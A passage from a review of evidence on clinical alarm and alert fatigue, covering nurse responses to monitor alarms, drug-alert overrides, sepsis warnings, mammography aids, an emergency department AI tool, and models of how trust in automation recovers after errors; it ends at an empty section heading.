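Bonafide's group later filmed 38 nurses caring for 100 children on one medical unit, for 551 hours in 2014 and 2015. Healio's *Nurse response time to alarms varies based on intuition* (2017) reports that only 50 of 11,745 alarms, or about 0.4%, were actionable. With more data, the researchers could analyse many factors together. This time, the number of nonactionable alarms in the previous two hours was not associated with response time, though several other factors were.

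| Factor | Faster responses (median minutes) | Slower responses (median minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| Type of alarm | Lethal heart rhythm: 1.2 | Any other: 10.4 |
| Nurse's patients | One: 3.5 | More than one: 10.6 |
| Nurse's experience | Under a year: 4.4 | A year or more: 8.8 |
| Child's service | Complex care: 5.3 | Other: 11.1 |
| Earlier alarms from the child | One had needed intervention: 5.5 | None had: 10.7 |
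| Family in the room | Absent: 6.3 | Present: 11.7 |

Response times also grew by 15% with each hour of the shift, according to HealthExec's *Nurse response times vary with pediatric monitor alarms*. If that growth compounds, a response that takes five minutes at the start of a shift takes about 15 minutes eight hours later.

Bonafide's group concluded that nurses use rules of thumb to estimate how likely an alarm is to signal a threat to life. Most of the factors in the table fit this explanation. Children with complex conditions are more likely to deteriorate. An earlier alarm that needed intervention shows the child is unstable, and the group had predicted in 2015 that such an alarm would speed up later responses. A parent at the bedside would probably call for help if the child looked ill, so a nurse who hears no call has some reason to think the child is fine.

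Nurses responded quickly to lethal-rhythm alarms even though those alarms are often false. In the 2015 study the monitors gave only five of them, and all five were invalid. Nurses therefore can't have been going by probability alone. The threshold rule can still explain their speed, because it also counts the harm of missing a real emergency, which here could be a child's death. Either that rule or a shortage of time could equally well explain the effect of having a single patient.

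Children's Hospital of Philadelphia's *How Can We Improve Nurse Response Times to Bedside Alarms?* gives an average response time of seven minutes for all alarms and under one minute for actionable ones. This difference is the best evidence that nurses were sorting alarms well rather than neglecting them indiscriminately, but it comes from at most 50 alarms. The definition of "actionable" may also exaggerate the difference. An alarm counts as actionable if the nurse treats a problem, and a nurse who arrives quickly is more likely to find one that still needs treatment.

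The larger study suggested that long-term exposure to nonactionable alarms may matter more than exposure in the previous two hours, according to HealthExec. Fatigue from long-term exposure could explain why nurses responded more slowly as the shift went on and why experienced nurses were slower. But nurses late in a shift are also tired in general and know their patients better, and experienced nurses may be better at telling which alarms can wait. Chronic alarm fatigue should make experienced nurses slower even for actionable alarms, while better judgement should not, but fifty actionable alarms are too few to test this.

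The two Philadelphia studies conflict less than they seem to. The larger one took place on a medical unit, and in the smaller one, the median response time on the ward also hardly changed with the number of alarms. The smaller study's steep rise in intensive care was based on 219 alarms, and it can't be checked against the larger study, which had no intensive care patients.

### How nurses decide which alarms can wait

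Direct observation also suggests that nurses sort alarms by context. For *Nurse Responses to Physiologic Monitor Alarms on a General Pediatric Unit* (2019), researchers followed nine nurses at a children's hospital for 61 patient-hours. The nurses decided not to respond to 67% of the alarms they heard from outside the room, without assessing them further. The reason they gave most often was that the situation reassured them, for example because a medical team was already with the child. Only 14 of the 207 recorded responses led the nurse to intervene. With an observer beside them, the nurses may have given more sensible reasons than they would have acted on alone, but those reasons match the pattern in the video data.

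Joshi, van de Mortel and colleagues studied ten premature infants in a Dutch neonatal unit with private rooms (*The heuristics of nurse responsiveness to critical patient monitor and ventilator alarms*, 2017). Over 2,369 hours, the monitors and ventilators gave 5,967 critical alarms. When an alarm sounded with no nurse in the room, one arrived within 90 seconds only 26% of the time.

That figure probably overstates the problem. Half of the low-oxygen alarms lasted 10 seconds or less, and half of the slow-heartbeat alarms 6 seconds or less, so many had ended before a nurse could have reached the bedside. Critical alarms also went to handheld devices, and nurses could look up the infant's signals on a central screen. The odds of a response rose by 15% for every extra 20 seconds an alarm lasted. Waiting to see whether an alarm stops is therefore a simple way to improve its predictive value,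 but it delays help for an infant who needs it.

Responses also depended on the type of alarm and the infant's condition. Compared with low-oxygen alarms, the odds of a response were 47% higher for slow-heartbeat alarms and 65% lower for ventilator alarms. Differences between infants explained 30% of the variation in responses. Nurses responded more readily to infants with acute problems such as sepsis or bleeding in the brain, and less readily to those with chronic lung disease, whose oxygen often drops and recovers by itself. The results show how nurses choose between alarms, but not whether hearing false alarms makes them less responsive overall, because Joshi and colleagues did not count how many each nurse had recently heard.

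They also gave 56 nurses on the unit a questionnaire. Only 23% said they go to the room immediately after a critical alarm, close to the 26% on video. Most nurses considered critical alarms relevant and did not feel they received more alarms than they could handle. They wanted to keep even the less urgent "yellow" alarms, which they rarely respond to. As Ruppel argued about ICU alarms, an alarm can still inform a nurse when nobody goes to the room, and studies that time only room visits don't measure this.

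### Emergency departments

*Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department* (Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues, 2025) is the largest recent study of behaviour. It covers 396,011 alarms over two months in the emergency departments of three Swedish hospitals. Staff in emergency departments share open spaces and often have no fixed responsibility for a given monitor. About 85% of the alarms were technical, for problems such as a loose electrode. The median time until someone confirmed an alarm on the monitor was 11 seconds for high-severity alarms and 132 seconds for low-severity ones.

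Confirmation took longer in hours with more alarms, but the difference was tiny for serious alarms. Their median confirmation time rose by one second for every 128 additional alarms per hour, compared with one second for every 4.8 additional alarms per hour for low-severity alarms.

Technical alarms alone varied from about 100 per hour at 5 a.m. to about 350 in the afternoon. If response time rises linearly with the number of alarms, 250 more per hour would add about two seconds for high-severity alarms and about 52 seconds for low-severity ones. Staff may therefore be prioritizing the serious alarms and letting the others wait. Simple desensitization to beeping would probably slow the response to both, although the monitors use different sounds for the two levels, and staff may become less desensitized to the louder or stranger one.

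Busy hours also bring more patients and more work, so the alarms may not have caused the extra delay. Johansson and colleagues couldn't tell true alarms from false ones, and they measured alarms for the whole department, not for each nurse. Confirmation is also an ambiguous sign of a response, because someone may press the button without looking at the patient, or treat the patient first and press it later. Staff have little reason to hurry to confirm a low-severity alarm, since it stops by itself once the patient's readings return to normal.

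The researchers also interviewed 20 staff members. One nurse with eight years of experience compared the alarms to the boy who cried wolf. Some staff thought that frequent alarms delayed responses, while others believed that colleagues still reacted quickly to the most serious ones. The timing data are closer to the second view.

### What nurses report, and what "alarm fatigue" means

Nurses report a much worse problem in questionnaires than video recordings show. *The Impact of Frequent Alarm Exposure on Intensive Care Nurses* (Bråberg, Vesterlund and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 13 studies of how alarms affect ICU nurses. In one of those studies, 93% of nurses said alarm fatigue leads to silencing or ignoring alarms. In another, 87% said alarms interfere with their work. In *Barriers to managing clinical alarms in intensive care units*, a survey by Brazilian researchers in which 92 of 200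 invited staff took part, 85% of the nurses said frequent false alarms reduce attention or response.

Such answers are good evidence that alarms distress nurses and that nurses believe false alarms change their behaviour. But few people can observe what makes them slower, so the answers are weak evidence that false alarms actually have this effect. Nurses in the Dutch study estimated their overall response rate well, but a significant number also said they respond faster when parents are in the room, whereas the Philadelphia videos showed slower responses when parents were there. The units differed, so both could be right, but the contrast is a reason not to rely on nurses' own explanations.

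Surveys also make it hard to tell cause from effect. *The association between alarm burden and nurse burnout in U.S. hospitals* (2024) found that nurses who at least occasionally had to delay their response to alarms had about twice the odds of high burnout. Understaffing could cause both the delays and the burnout. If exposure to alarms causes fatigue, nurses who work more days should report more of it. In *Assessment of alarm fatigue among intensive care unit nurses*, those who worked more than eight days a month at a German university hospital did not report significantly more fatigue than those who worked fewer. But with only 70 nurses, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference.

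Part of the disagreement about alarm fatigue comes from its definition. *Alarm fatigue in healthcare*, a 2025 review, notes that researchers have never agreed on one. Drew and colleagues define it by its supposed cause, which is that numerous alarms desensitize clinicians. Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanism, contributing factors, and coping strategies of alarm fatigue in intensive care*, define it as longer response times and lower response rates. A nurse who leaves an alarm because a doctor is already at the bedside has alarm fatigue by this second definition. Slow responses then count as alarm fatigue whatever their cause, so evidence of them doesn't show that nurses have become desensitized.

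Zhu and colleagues' interviews with 27 Chinese ICU nurses suggest that several processes can affect how the same nurse responds to alarms. New nurses often stopped what they were doing for any alarm, or failed to notice one sounding beside them. With experience, they learned to recognize a device by its sound and to finish a task first if the alarm could wait. Some later described a kind of immunity, in which they heard the alarms but were less alert to them. Both the prioritizing and the immunity would look like slower responses on video.

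Nurses are slow to answer many monitor alarms, and they respond more slowly when they have more patients or have worked for longer. The evidence that false alarms themselves slow them down is weak. The 2015 association was not adjusted for workload and disappeared in the larger study, and Voepel-Lewis and colleagues found no association with false alarms in particular. In one hospital project, response times did not improve even after alarms per patient fell by more than 70% (Medical Xpress, 2017). Selective judgement explains more of the measured behaviour than general desensitization does. But the studies cover only hours or days, and each nurse had already heard thousands of alarms. If years of exposure had slowed all of them equally, comparisons between busy and quiet periods would not reveal it.

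### Deaths and other harm

Hospitals and regulators worry about alarm fatigue mainly because patients have died after alarms went unanswered. Drew and colleagues describe a 2010 death at a prestigious US medical centre. The monitor gave several low-heart-rate alarms before the patient's heart stopped, but nobody working on the unit that day recalled hearing them. Federal investigators concluded that alarm fatigue had contributed to the death.

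The Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, received reports of 98 alarm-related events between January 2009 and June 2012. Zhu and colleagues report that 80 patients died and 13 suffered permanent loss of function in these events. They say the true number may be up to ten times higher.

These reports show that unanswered and missing alarms can be fatal, but not how often false alarms are the reason. They include no comparison with units that have fewer false alarms, and an investigator who knows that a patient died may be quick to blame fatigue. Some cases are also not examples of slow responses, because no alarm sounded. Bråberg and colleagues describe one patient who died after staff turned the alarms off following surgery and didn't turn them back on, and another who died of low oxygen while the monitoring equipment was switched off. False alarms may still have contributed, because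 they give staff a reason to switch alarms off. Zhu and colleagues interviewed a nurse who had seen coworkers turn off blood pressure monitoring to prevent alarms.

Switching off an alarm also changes the problem from compliance (whether staff respond to alarms) to reliance (whether they trust silence), because other staff may assume that a quiet monitor means a stable patient. Video studies that time responses to alarms can't detect this danger, so their fairly reassuring results for actionable alarms don't apply to it.

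None of the video studies tested whether heavier exposure to false alarms led to more deaths or injuries. Such a test would be expensive because actionable alarms are rare. The larger Philadelphia study recorded one for every 11 hours of video. At that rate, collecting 1,000 would take about 11,000 hours. Joshi and colleagues cite a cost of more than $300 to record and analyse each hour of video, so the total would be at least $3.3 million.

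## How do clinicians treat drug alerts, sepsis warnings and image-reading aids that are often wrong?

Electronic records log every drug alert and what the prescriber did next, so researchers can study millions of responses. Prescribers override most of these alerts. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) reviewed 44 studies of drug-interaction alerts and estimated an override rate of 79.8%, with individual studies ranging from 55% to 96%. The share of overrides that were inappropriate varied far more, from 3.2% to over 90%.

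### Override rates and appropriate overrides

Prescribers may override two kinds of alert equally often but be right to override only one of them. The studies collected in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* include several examples.

| Alerts | Overridden | Overrides judged appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Drug allergy, outpatients | 77% | 92% |
| Kidney function, same outpatient study | 78% | 12% |
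| Drug interaction, one ICU | about 87% | 0% |
| Drug interaction, another ICU | 92% | 82% |

The outpatient prescribers were usually right to override allergy alerts and usually wrong to override alerts about drugs that require caution in patients with poor kidney function. Their override rates don't show this difference. The gap between the two ICUs may be due more to the reviewers than to the doctors, because each research team set its own criteria.

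A high share of appropriate overrides also does not necessarily show that doctors considered each alert carefully. In *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support*, Park, Chae and colleagues (2022) had a physician, a pharmacist and a nurse review 382 alerts from an emergency department in Seoul. Doctors had overridden 92.9% of the alerts, and the reviewers judged 92.4% of the doctors' responses appropriate. Only 28 of the alerts (7.3%) were clinically relevant, so a doctor who dismissed every alert unread would have responded appropriately about 93% of the time.

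Comparing how doctors treat relevant and irrelevant alerts is more informative. In Seoul, doctors followed 13 of the 28 relevant alerts and at most 14 of the 354 irrelevant ones. They seem to have told the two apart to some extent, but the definition of relevance exaggerates the difference, because reviewers counted an alert as relevant only if it had helped the doctor. The reviewers also agreed only moderately on which alerts were relevant, and Park and colleagues had deliberately chosen alerts that doctors often overrode.

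The log undercounted overrides. It recorded 182 of the 382 alerts as not overridden because the doctor had withdrawn the order, but a review found that at least 155 of these were overrides. Many doctors had placed the same order again within 48 hours.

All five studies in the review of appropriateness that looked for drug-related harm found more of it after inappropriate overrides. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* cites a sixfold increase in risk. Yet interaction alerts seem to prevent little harm on average. *Effect of electronic drug-drug interaction alerts on patient and clinician outcomes* (Holbrook, Silva and colleagues, 2025) combined eight studies with 43,413 patients. The alerts changed prescribing modestly, but the small drop in harmful interactions could have been due to chance (odds ratio 0.86, 95% confidence interval 0.56 to 1.34).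 Prescribers therefore have some evidence for doubting the average interaction alert, even though a few of the alerts matter a great deal.

### Habit or judgement?

Many authors treat high override rates as proof of alert fatigue. Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, examined 22 systematic reviews and found that only one gave a way to measure fatigue, using the number of alerts as a stand-in. They propose measuring fatigue as a sustained fall in appropriate responses from an established baseline. They also point out that if fatigue causes overrides, we would expect prescribers to override different types of alert at similar rates, whatever their importance.

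*Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts* reports that prescribers at an Alabama hospital overrode 98.5% of allergy alerts about potentially life-threatening reactions and 98.9% of the others. An earlier dose is a good reason to override, because the patient probably tolerated the drug, but the override rate was almost the same with an earlier dose on record (98.9%) as without one (98.8%). Doctors there told the researchers informally that they often see these alerts coming and pick a meaningless reason for the override, such as the default.

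Even a careful prescriber may also have found few alerts worth separating from the rest. Only 9.7% were for the exact drug on the patient's allergy list. The others were for drugs related to a listed one, and many such pairs carry a low risk of cross-reaction.

Prescribers at Sanford Health, a US health system, responded very differently to a more specific alert. It flags patients whose gene variants make them clear common painkillers such as ibuprofen slowly, which raises their risk of side effects. In *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice*, Massmann, Petry and colleagues (2025) found that prescribers accepted 62.6% of 2,361 such alerts. They accepted 96.1% for patients with no earlier prescription for these drugs, 70.8% when the last prescription was more than 409 days old, and 25.1% when it was more recent.

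The software removed the painkiller from the order by default for new and returning patients alike. This made the alert easy to accept, but it can't explain why prescribers treated the two groups so differently. They were probably judging that a patient who had taken the drug without trouble could go on taking it. That reasoning is only partly sound, because long use of these drugs at high doses can cause stomach bleeding. The yearly override rate stayed between 34% and 40% from 2020 to 2024, so these prescribers didn't lose interest in the alert as it became familiar.

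Dismissing an alert can also involve both habit and judgement. Newton, Bamgboje-Ayodele and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 junior doctors in Australia for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*. Many said they could recognize an alert from its title, colours or layout and dismiss it quickly and correctly, often without feeling fatigued. Others described clicking automatically or no longer noticing alerts. Some doctors became more careful after making an error, but the old habit tended to return once nothing had gone wrong for a while.

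### Overload or desensitization?

Prescribers may override alerts because they have too much to process or because they have become used to them, and an override log alone can't show which. In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (2017), Ancker, Edwards and colleagues tested both explanations on the records of 112 primary care clinicians at a network of health centres in and around New York. Between January 2010 and June 2013, these clinicians received 1,266,325 practice reminders, such as prompts for a vaccine or a cancer screening, and 326,203 alerts about drug interactions and allergies. They typically accepted about a fifth of the reminders but less than 1% of the drug alerts.

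If overload is the cause, clinicians should accept fewer alerts when they have more work, more complicated patients or more uninformative alerts. Ancker and colleagues couldn't review over a million alerts by hand, so they used repeats as a proxy for uninformative alerts. An alert was a repeat if the same clinician had already received it for the same patient that year. If desensitization is the cause, clinicians should accept a new alert most often early on, then less often over time.

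| Prediction: clinicians accept fewer alerts when ... | Practice reminders | Drug alerts |
|---|---|---|
| they see more patients or have more visits | Not supported | Not supported |
| their patients have more illnesses | Supported before adjustment for other factors, borderline after it | Supported before adjustment, not after it |
| they receive more alerts of that kind per visit | Supported: 30% lower acceptance per extra reminder | No clear association |
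| more of the alerts are repeats | Supported: 10% lower acceptance per 5-percentage-point rise in repeats | 13% lower per 5 points before adjustment; 16% lower but uncertain after it |
| a new alert has been in use for longer | Not supported, in a test of six reminders | Not tested |

These reductions are relative. A clinician who accepts 20% of reminders would be expected to accept 14% with one more reminder per visit, and about 10% with two more. If the share of reminders that were repeats rose from 25% to 45%, acceptance would fall from 20% to about 13%. The results for drug alerts also suggest that acceptance falls as repeats increase, but it was already so close to zero that it could not fall much further.

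Clinicians' workload made no difference, which is evidence against the idea that they ignore alerts simply because they are busy. But yearly totals of patients and visits are crude measures of workload that miss a single rushed afternoon. Clinicians who received more drug alerts per visit also accepted more reminders, which is even harder to explain by overload. Ancker and colleagues suspect that an unmeasured difference between patients, such as the number of drugs they take, explains this.

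The link with repeats could also arise because ignoring reminders leads to more repeats. If a clinician ignores a reminder about an overdue vaccine, the software will probably show it again at the next visit. Clinicians who ignore more reminders for any reason would then receive more repeats and more reminders per visit. The study compared clinicians with each other, so it can't rule this out.

Clinicians' responses to repeated reminders suggest that they mostly stick to a decision about a patient. They overrode 87.9% of repeats after overriding the first reminder and 51.9% after accepting it. For drug alerts, the figures were 99.9% and 58.4%. If nothing about the patient has changed, repeating the earlier decision is reasonable even for a clinician who trusts the software.

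The test of desensitization was weak. Only six new reminders, shown to 46 clinicians, had enough data. Response to one peaked early and then declined, but it was for flu vaccination in older people, and patients seen later in the season had probably been vaccinated elsewhere. Response to two others rose slowly for six months before declining slowly, and three had no clear pattern. These clinicians typically received more than 4,000 reminders a year, so they may have been desensitized to all reminders before the new ones arrived. Ancker and colleagues cite an earlier trial in which doctors' response to alerts about patients who might join a clinical study fell from about 50% to about 35% over 36 weeks.

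Nurse practitioners and physicians used the same software, but nurse practitioners accepted drug alerts about 4.6 times as often, after adjustment for how ill their patients were. Ancker and colleagues suggest that nurse practitioners have less training in pharmacology and so learn more from an alert. A physician who overrides an alert because they already know the information in it may trust the software just as much.

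### Sepsis warnings

Clinicians can't tell at a glance whether a sepsis warning is right, whereas a prescriber can often judge a drug alert from the patient's chart. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (2021), Wong, Otles and colleagues tested the first version of Epic's model on 38,455 hospitalizations at the University of Michigan, 7% of which involved sepsis. With an alert threshold of 6, the model flagged 18% of all hospitalizations but only 33% of those with sepsis. Only 12% of the flagged hospitalizations involved sepsis.

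Clinicians could also infer little from the absence of a warning, since about 5% of the patients the model did not flag had sepsis, compared with 7% of all patients. Many of its correct warnings would have come too late to help. It flagged only 183 patients with sepsis whom doctors had failed to treat with antibiotics in time, or 7% of all patients with sepsis. A clinician at that hospital would have had good reason to give the score little weight, but the Michigan study evaluated only the scores, not how clinicians used them.

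Clinicians' responses are better documented for the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), developed at Johns Hopkins University. *Factors driving provider adoption of the TREWS machine learning-based early warning system* (2022), by Henry, Adams and colleagues, covers two years of its use at five hospitals. TREWS flagged 82% of 9,805 sepsis cases. Physicians and other senior clinicians evaluated 89% of its alerts and confirmed 38% of those they evaluated, or about a third of all alerts.

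The 38% is not directly comparable with the 12% from Michigan. The Michigan researchers applied a fixed definition of sepsis to the records afterwards, whereas a TREWS confirmation is the opinion of a clinician who has just seen the alert and may have been swayed by it. The two hospital systems also had different patients. Clinicians kept evaluating nearly nine in ten TREWS alerts although they did not confirm most of them, so frequent false alerts don't necessarily stop clinicians from looking.

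Clinicians who had already dealt with a TREWS sepsis alert were more likely to respond to later ones, and more likely to confirm alerts for patients who did have sepsis. The cry-wolf effect would have made them less likely to respond, since most of their earlier alerts had probably seemed wrong. But clinicians who like a tool also use it more, so experience with the alerts may not be why they responded more.

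*Prospective, multi-site study of patient outcomes after implementation of the TREWS machine learning-based early warning system for sepsis* (Adams, Henry and colleagues, 2022) studied 6,877 patients with sepsis whom TREWS flagged before they received antibiotics. After adjustment for how ill the patients were, deaths in hospital were 3.3 percentage points lower when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours. The researchers did not assign patients at random. Clinicians may confirm quickly when sepsis is obvious or when the ward is well staffed, and either could improve survival regardless of the alert.

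Both systems have changed since these studies. Hospitals can train the second version of Epic's model on their own patients' data, and Wong, Currey and colleagues found in their four-system comparison that its alerts were true more often than the first version's. Bayesian Health, a company founded by one of the Johns Hopkins researchers, sells a system based on TREWS. In 2024 the US Food and Drug Administration also authorized the Sepsis ImmunoScore, which combines blood tests with other data from the patient's record. Hospitals in 2026 can therefore buy better warning systems than the one in the Michigan study, but most alerts from Epic's current model are still false.

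### Marks on mammograms

Computer-aided detection (CAD) is an older kind of software that marks suspicious spots on mammograms. US clinics adopted it widely after regulators approved the first system in 1998. Early systems typically placed about two false marks on each woman's set of images. If 5 of every 1,000 women screened have cancer and the software marks all five cancers, a radiologist sees about 2,000 false marks and five correct ones, so about one mark in 400 points to a cancer.

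Radiologists using computer-aided detection (CAD) on mammograms had to dismiss nearly all of the software's marks to avoid recalling nearly every woman, and they also dismissed many correct ones. In *Clinically missed cancer* (2012), Nishikawa, Schmidt and colleagues asked eight radiologists to read mammograms with CAD, including images of cancers missed at screening. The radiologists ignored about 70% of the software's correct marks.

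Distrust is one possible reason, but the radiologists may well have looked at each marked spot, which takes a second or two, and decided that it was harmless. Other radiologists had already missed these cancers, and a subtle cancer can look much like the normal tissue under a false mark. The low share of correct marks would still affect the decision. When only one in 400 is right, a mark adds very little to a radiologist's own impression, and a doubtful image will usually seem safe to pass.

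Zheng, Ganott and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of false marks in *Soft-copy mammographic readings with different computer-assisted detection cuing environments* (2001) by varying how many cancers the marks caught and how many false marks appeared on the same set of mammograms. Radiologists read less accurately when the marks were poor. They also found fewer abnormalities in areas without marks, so they seem to have treated a missing mark as evidence that an area was normal, even when the marks were unreliable.

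Computer-aided detection (CAD) brought no measurable benefit in everyday use. Lehman, Wellman and colleagues compared more than 600,000 digital mammograms read with and without it in *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (2015). Radiologists caught 85.3% of cancers with CAD and 87.3% without it, and specificity was almost identical.

Modern AI readers learn from large collections of images and make fewer false marks. In a German screening programme, radiologists could choose to read mammograms with an AI system. If a radiologist judged a mammogram normal but the AI rated it highly suspicious, a "safety net" showed the suspicious area and prompted the radiologist to look again. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports that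 this happened 3,959 times, in about 1.5% of the examinations read with AI. Radiologists accepted the warning 1,077 times, and 204 of these women had breast cancer.

At least 5% of the warnings were therefore correct. This is lower than for most of the laboratory systems described earlier, but about 20 times higher than one in 400. The radiologists rejected nearly three-quarters of the warnings, but they evidently didn't do so by reflex. Nobody investigated most of the women whose warnings were rejected, so it is unknown how many cancers the radiologists wrongly dismissed. The warnings were also rare and appeared only when the radiologist and the AI disagreed, so each one gave the radiologist new information.

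With modern AI, overreliance has become as much of a concern as dismissal. For *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms to rate, with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI, some of them deliberately wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82% and 46% correctly. The radiologists may have relied more on the later suggestions because the first ten were all correct and because a mistake would not harm a real patient.

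Radiologists can also give an accurate AI too little weight. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) had radiologists assess chest X-rays with and without an AI's predictions. Although the AI was more accurate than most of the radiologists, its predictions did not improve their accuracy on average, partly because they gave too much weight to their own reading. Whether radiologists overuse or underuse an AI probably depends on the task, how the software presents its result and how sure they already are.

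### An emergency department tool that doctors stopped opening

Doctors may also abandon a tool that is rarely wrong. A trial published in *Nature Medicine* in 2026 tested SHAKED, a decision support system built on several language models, for four weeks in a busy emergency department. The trial included 1,138 patients across one unit that had the tool and a parallel unit that did not. Expert reviewers rated 99 of 100 sampled outputs clinically appropriate, but use of the tool fell from 68% to 30% over the study (Yesil, 2026, *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress*).

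Doctors' odds of opening the tool also fell by 28% with each additional hour of a shift. If that effect compounds, a doctor with a 50% chance of opening it at the start of a shift has about a 7% chance eight hours later.

Yesil attributes the decline to fatigue. That is plausible for the decline within shifts, because tiredness wears off with sleep, whereas distrust learned from errors should last until the next shift. But doctors late in a shift may have more patients waiting or be preparing to hand them over, so lack of time could produce the same pattern. The tool had no visible effect on how long patients stayed (an average of 4.9 hours in both units), so doctors had little reason to think it was saving them time.

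Use fell by more than half over four weeks, which tiredness can't easily explain unless the shifts became harder. Distrust could explain the drop, but the doctors would have seen few errors if the sampled outputs were typical. They may have tried the tool while it was new and then used it only when it helped. The odds of use were about three times as high for radiology consultations, which suggests they were choosing when to open it. Correct advice can also be useless to a doctor who has already reached the same conclusion.

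Yesil mentions no measure of the doctors' trust, and doctors can open a tool without following its advice. Asking them to rate their trust each week and recording why they left the tool closed would help to distinguish distrust from lack of time or need.

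## Does a run of correct outputs restore trust in experiments?

In a laboratory, an experimenter can make a system give one wrong answer, then only correct ones for the rest of the session, and ask people to rate their trust after every answer. Researchers in hospitals can rarely do this, because the tool, the workload and the patients all change at the same time. Recovery is also easier to judge when a dependable system makes a single error, because both meanings of "recovery" then describe the same outcome.

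### How trust changes from one trial to the next

An influential early model comes from Lee and Moray's 1992 paper, *Trust, control strategies and allocation of function in human-machine systems*. Participants ran a simulated pasteurization plant with two pumps and a heater, each of which they could leave on automatic or control by hand. According to Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021), in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, the participants completed 60 trials over three days and rated their trust on a 10-point scale after each one. Pump faults began on trials 26 and 40. Trust grew slowly while the pump worked and fell sharply after the faults.

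Dekarske, Kong and Joshi (2024), in *Dynamic Human Trust Modeling of Autonomous Agents With Varying Capability and Strategy*, give the model as

T(t) = φ₁T(t−1) + A₁P(t) + A₁φ₂P(t−1) + A₂F(t) + A₂φ₃F(t−1) + e(t),

where T(t) is trust on trial t, P is how well the plant performed, F records a fault and e is random variation. The other letters are constants. The most important for recovery is φ₁, the share of the last trial's trust that carries over to the next.

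Suppose φ₁ is 0.8 and a fault on one trial lowers trust by 3 points. If the plant then works normally, and we leave out the terms for the previous trial's performance and fault, the loss shrinks by a fifth on every trial. It is 2.4 points after one good trial, about 1 point after five and 0.3 points after ten. A brief fault therefore lowers trust for several trials, but the effect fades. *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (Lee, 1992) reports that the effects of both brief and continuing faults did spread over several trials.

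Dekarske and colleagues caution that the rating instructions, which told participants to judge the plant's predictability and dependability, may have tied their trust to its performance more closely than usual.

Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, treat trust as a running tally of successes and failures:

trust = a ÷ (a + b).

The starting values of a and b reflect a person's initial attitude. Each success adds a fixed amount to a, and each failure adds a fixed amount to b. (In the full model, trust on each trial follows a beta distribution, a bell-like or skewed curve between 0 and 1, and this ratio is its average.)

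Take a nurse who starts with a = 8 and b = 2, which gives a trust of 0.80. If a failure adds 5 to b, trust falls to 8 ÷ 15, or 0.53. If a success adds 1 to a, the nurse needs 20 successes to get back to 0.80, since 28 ÷ 35 = 0.80. If a failure adds only 1, trust falls to 0.73 and four successes restore it. In general,

successes needed = k × T ÷ (1 − T),

where T is trust before the failure and k is how many times as much a failure adds as a success.

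| Starting a and b | Trust before the failure | Failure adds to b | Trust after the failure | Successes needed to return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 and 2 | 0.80 | 1 | 0.73 | 4 |
| 8 and 2 | 0.80 | 5 | 0.53 | 20 |
| 80 and 20 | 0.80 | 5 | 0.76 | 20 |
| 5 and 5 | 0.50 | 5 | 0.33 | 5 |
| 9 and 1 | 0.90 | 5 | 0.60 | 45 |

A person with ten times as much experience of the system (80 and 20) loses much less trust after a failure but needs just as many successes to regain it fully. People who trusted the system more to begin with need more successes.

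Guo and Yang tested the model on 39 people who steered four simulated drones while checking images for threats. The drones' threat detector was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, and participants rated their trust after each of 100 trials. The model's typical error was 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.101 for an adapted version of Lee and Moray's model. Guo and Yang's model was given each person's first ten ratings and then a new one every ten trials, so it never predicted far ahead.

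For most participants, failures affected trust more than successes did. But some people's trust fluctuated in ways the model couldn't predict, and four people reported very low trust almost throughout, which a run of correct detections did little to raise.

*Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions* (2025) presents a newer model that switches between several linear equations, so good and bad performance can change trust by different amounts. The main disagreement about recovery is still between Lee and Moray's model, in which the effect of an old fault fades away, and Guo and Yang's, in which the fault stays in b permanently and later successes only dilute it.

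### How much trust one error costs

Yang and colleagues measured how trust changes after single successes and failures. Their 75 participants looked at 150 pictures and were later shown pairs of pictures and asked which one they had seen. On each of 40 trials, they chose alone, received a recommendation from an automated aid, chose again and learned whether their final answer was correct. The aid was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, depending on the group. On a scale from 0 to 100, trust rose by an average of 1.2 to 1.9 points after a correct recommendation and fell by 3.7 to 5.0 points after a wrong one. At those rates, about three correct recommendations make up for a wrong one.

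Much of this difference, which researchers call a negativity bias, may be simple arithmetic, because someone who expects success learns more from a failure. Even if failures and successes have equal weight in Guo and Yang's model, a person with a = 8 and b = 2 gains 0.018 in trust after a success and loses 0.073 after a failure, which is four times as much.

At the end of Yang's experiment, average trust was about 71 out of 100. At that level, a person who weighted failures and successes equally would lose about 2.4 times as much trust after a failure as they would gain after a success. In the two comparisons where only the aid's correctness differed, the actual ratios were about 2.6 and 3.1. This check is rough because it applies one average to everybody, but it suggests that participants gave failures only slightly more weight than successes. If their trust had been 80 out of 100, they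 would probably have needed about five successes to recover from a failure, not 20.

The changes in trust also depended on participants' own answers. Trust rose by 1.9 points when a correct recommendation led participants to fix their own mistake, but by only 1.2 when they had already been right. It fell by 5.0 points when bad advice led them to abandon a correct answer and by 3.7 when they kept it. If clinicians react in the same way, a correct alert will restore less trust when the doctor already knew the information than when they had overlooked it.

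### Recovery after one error and after several

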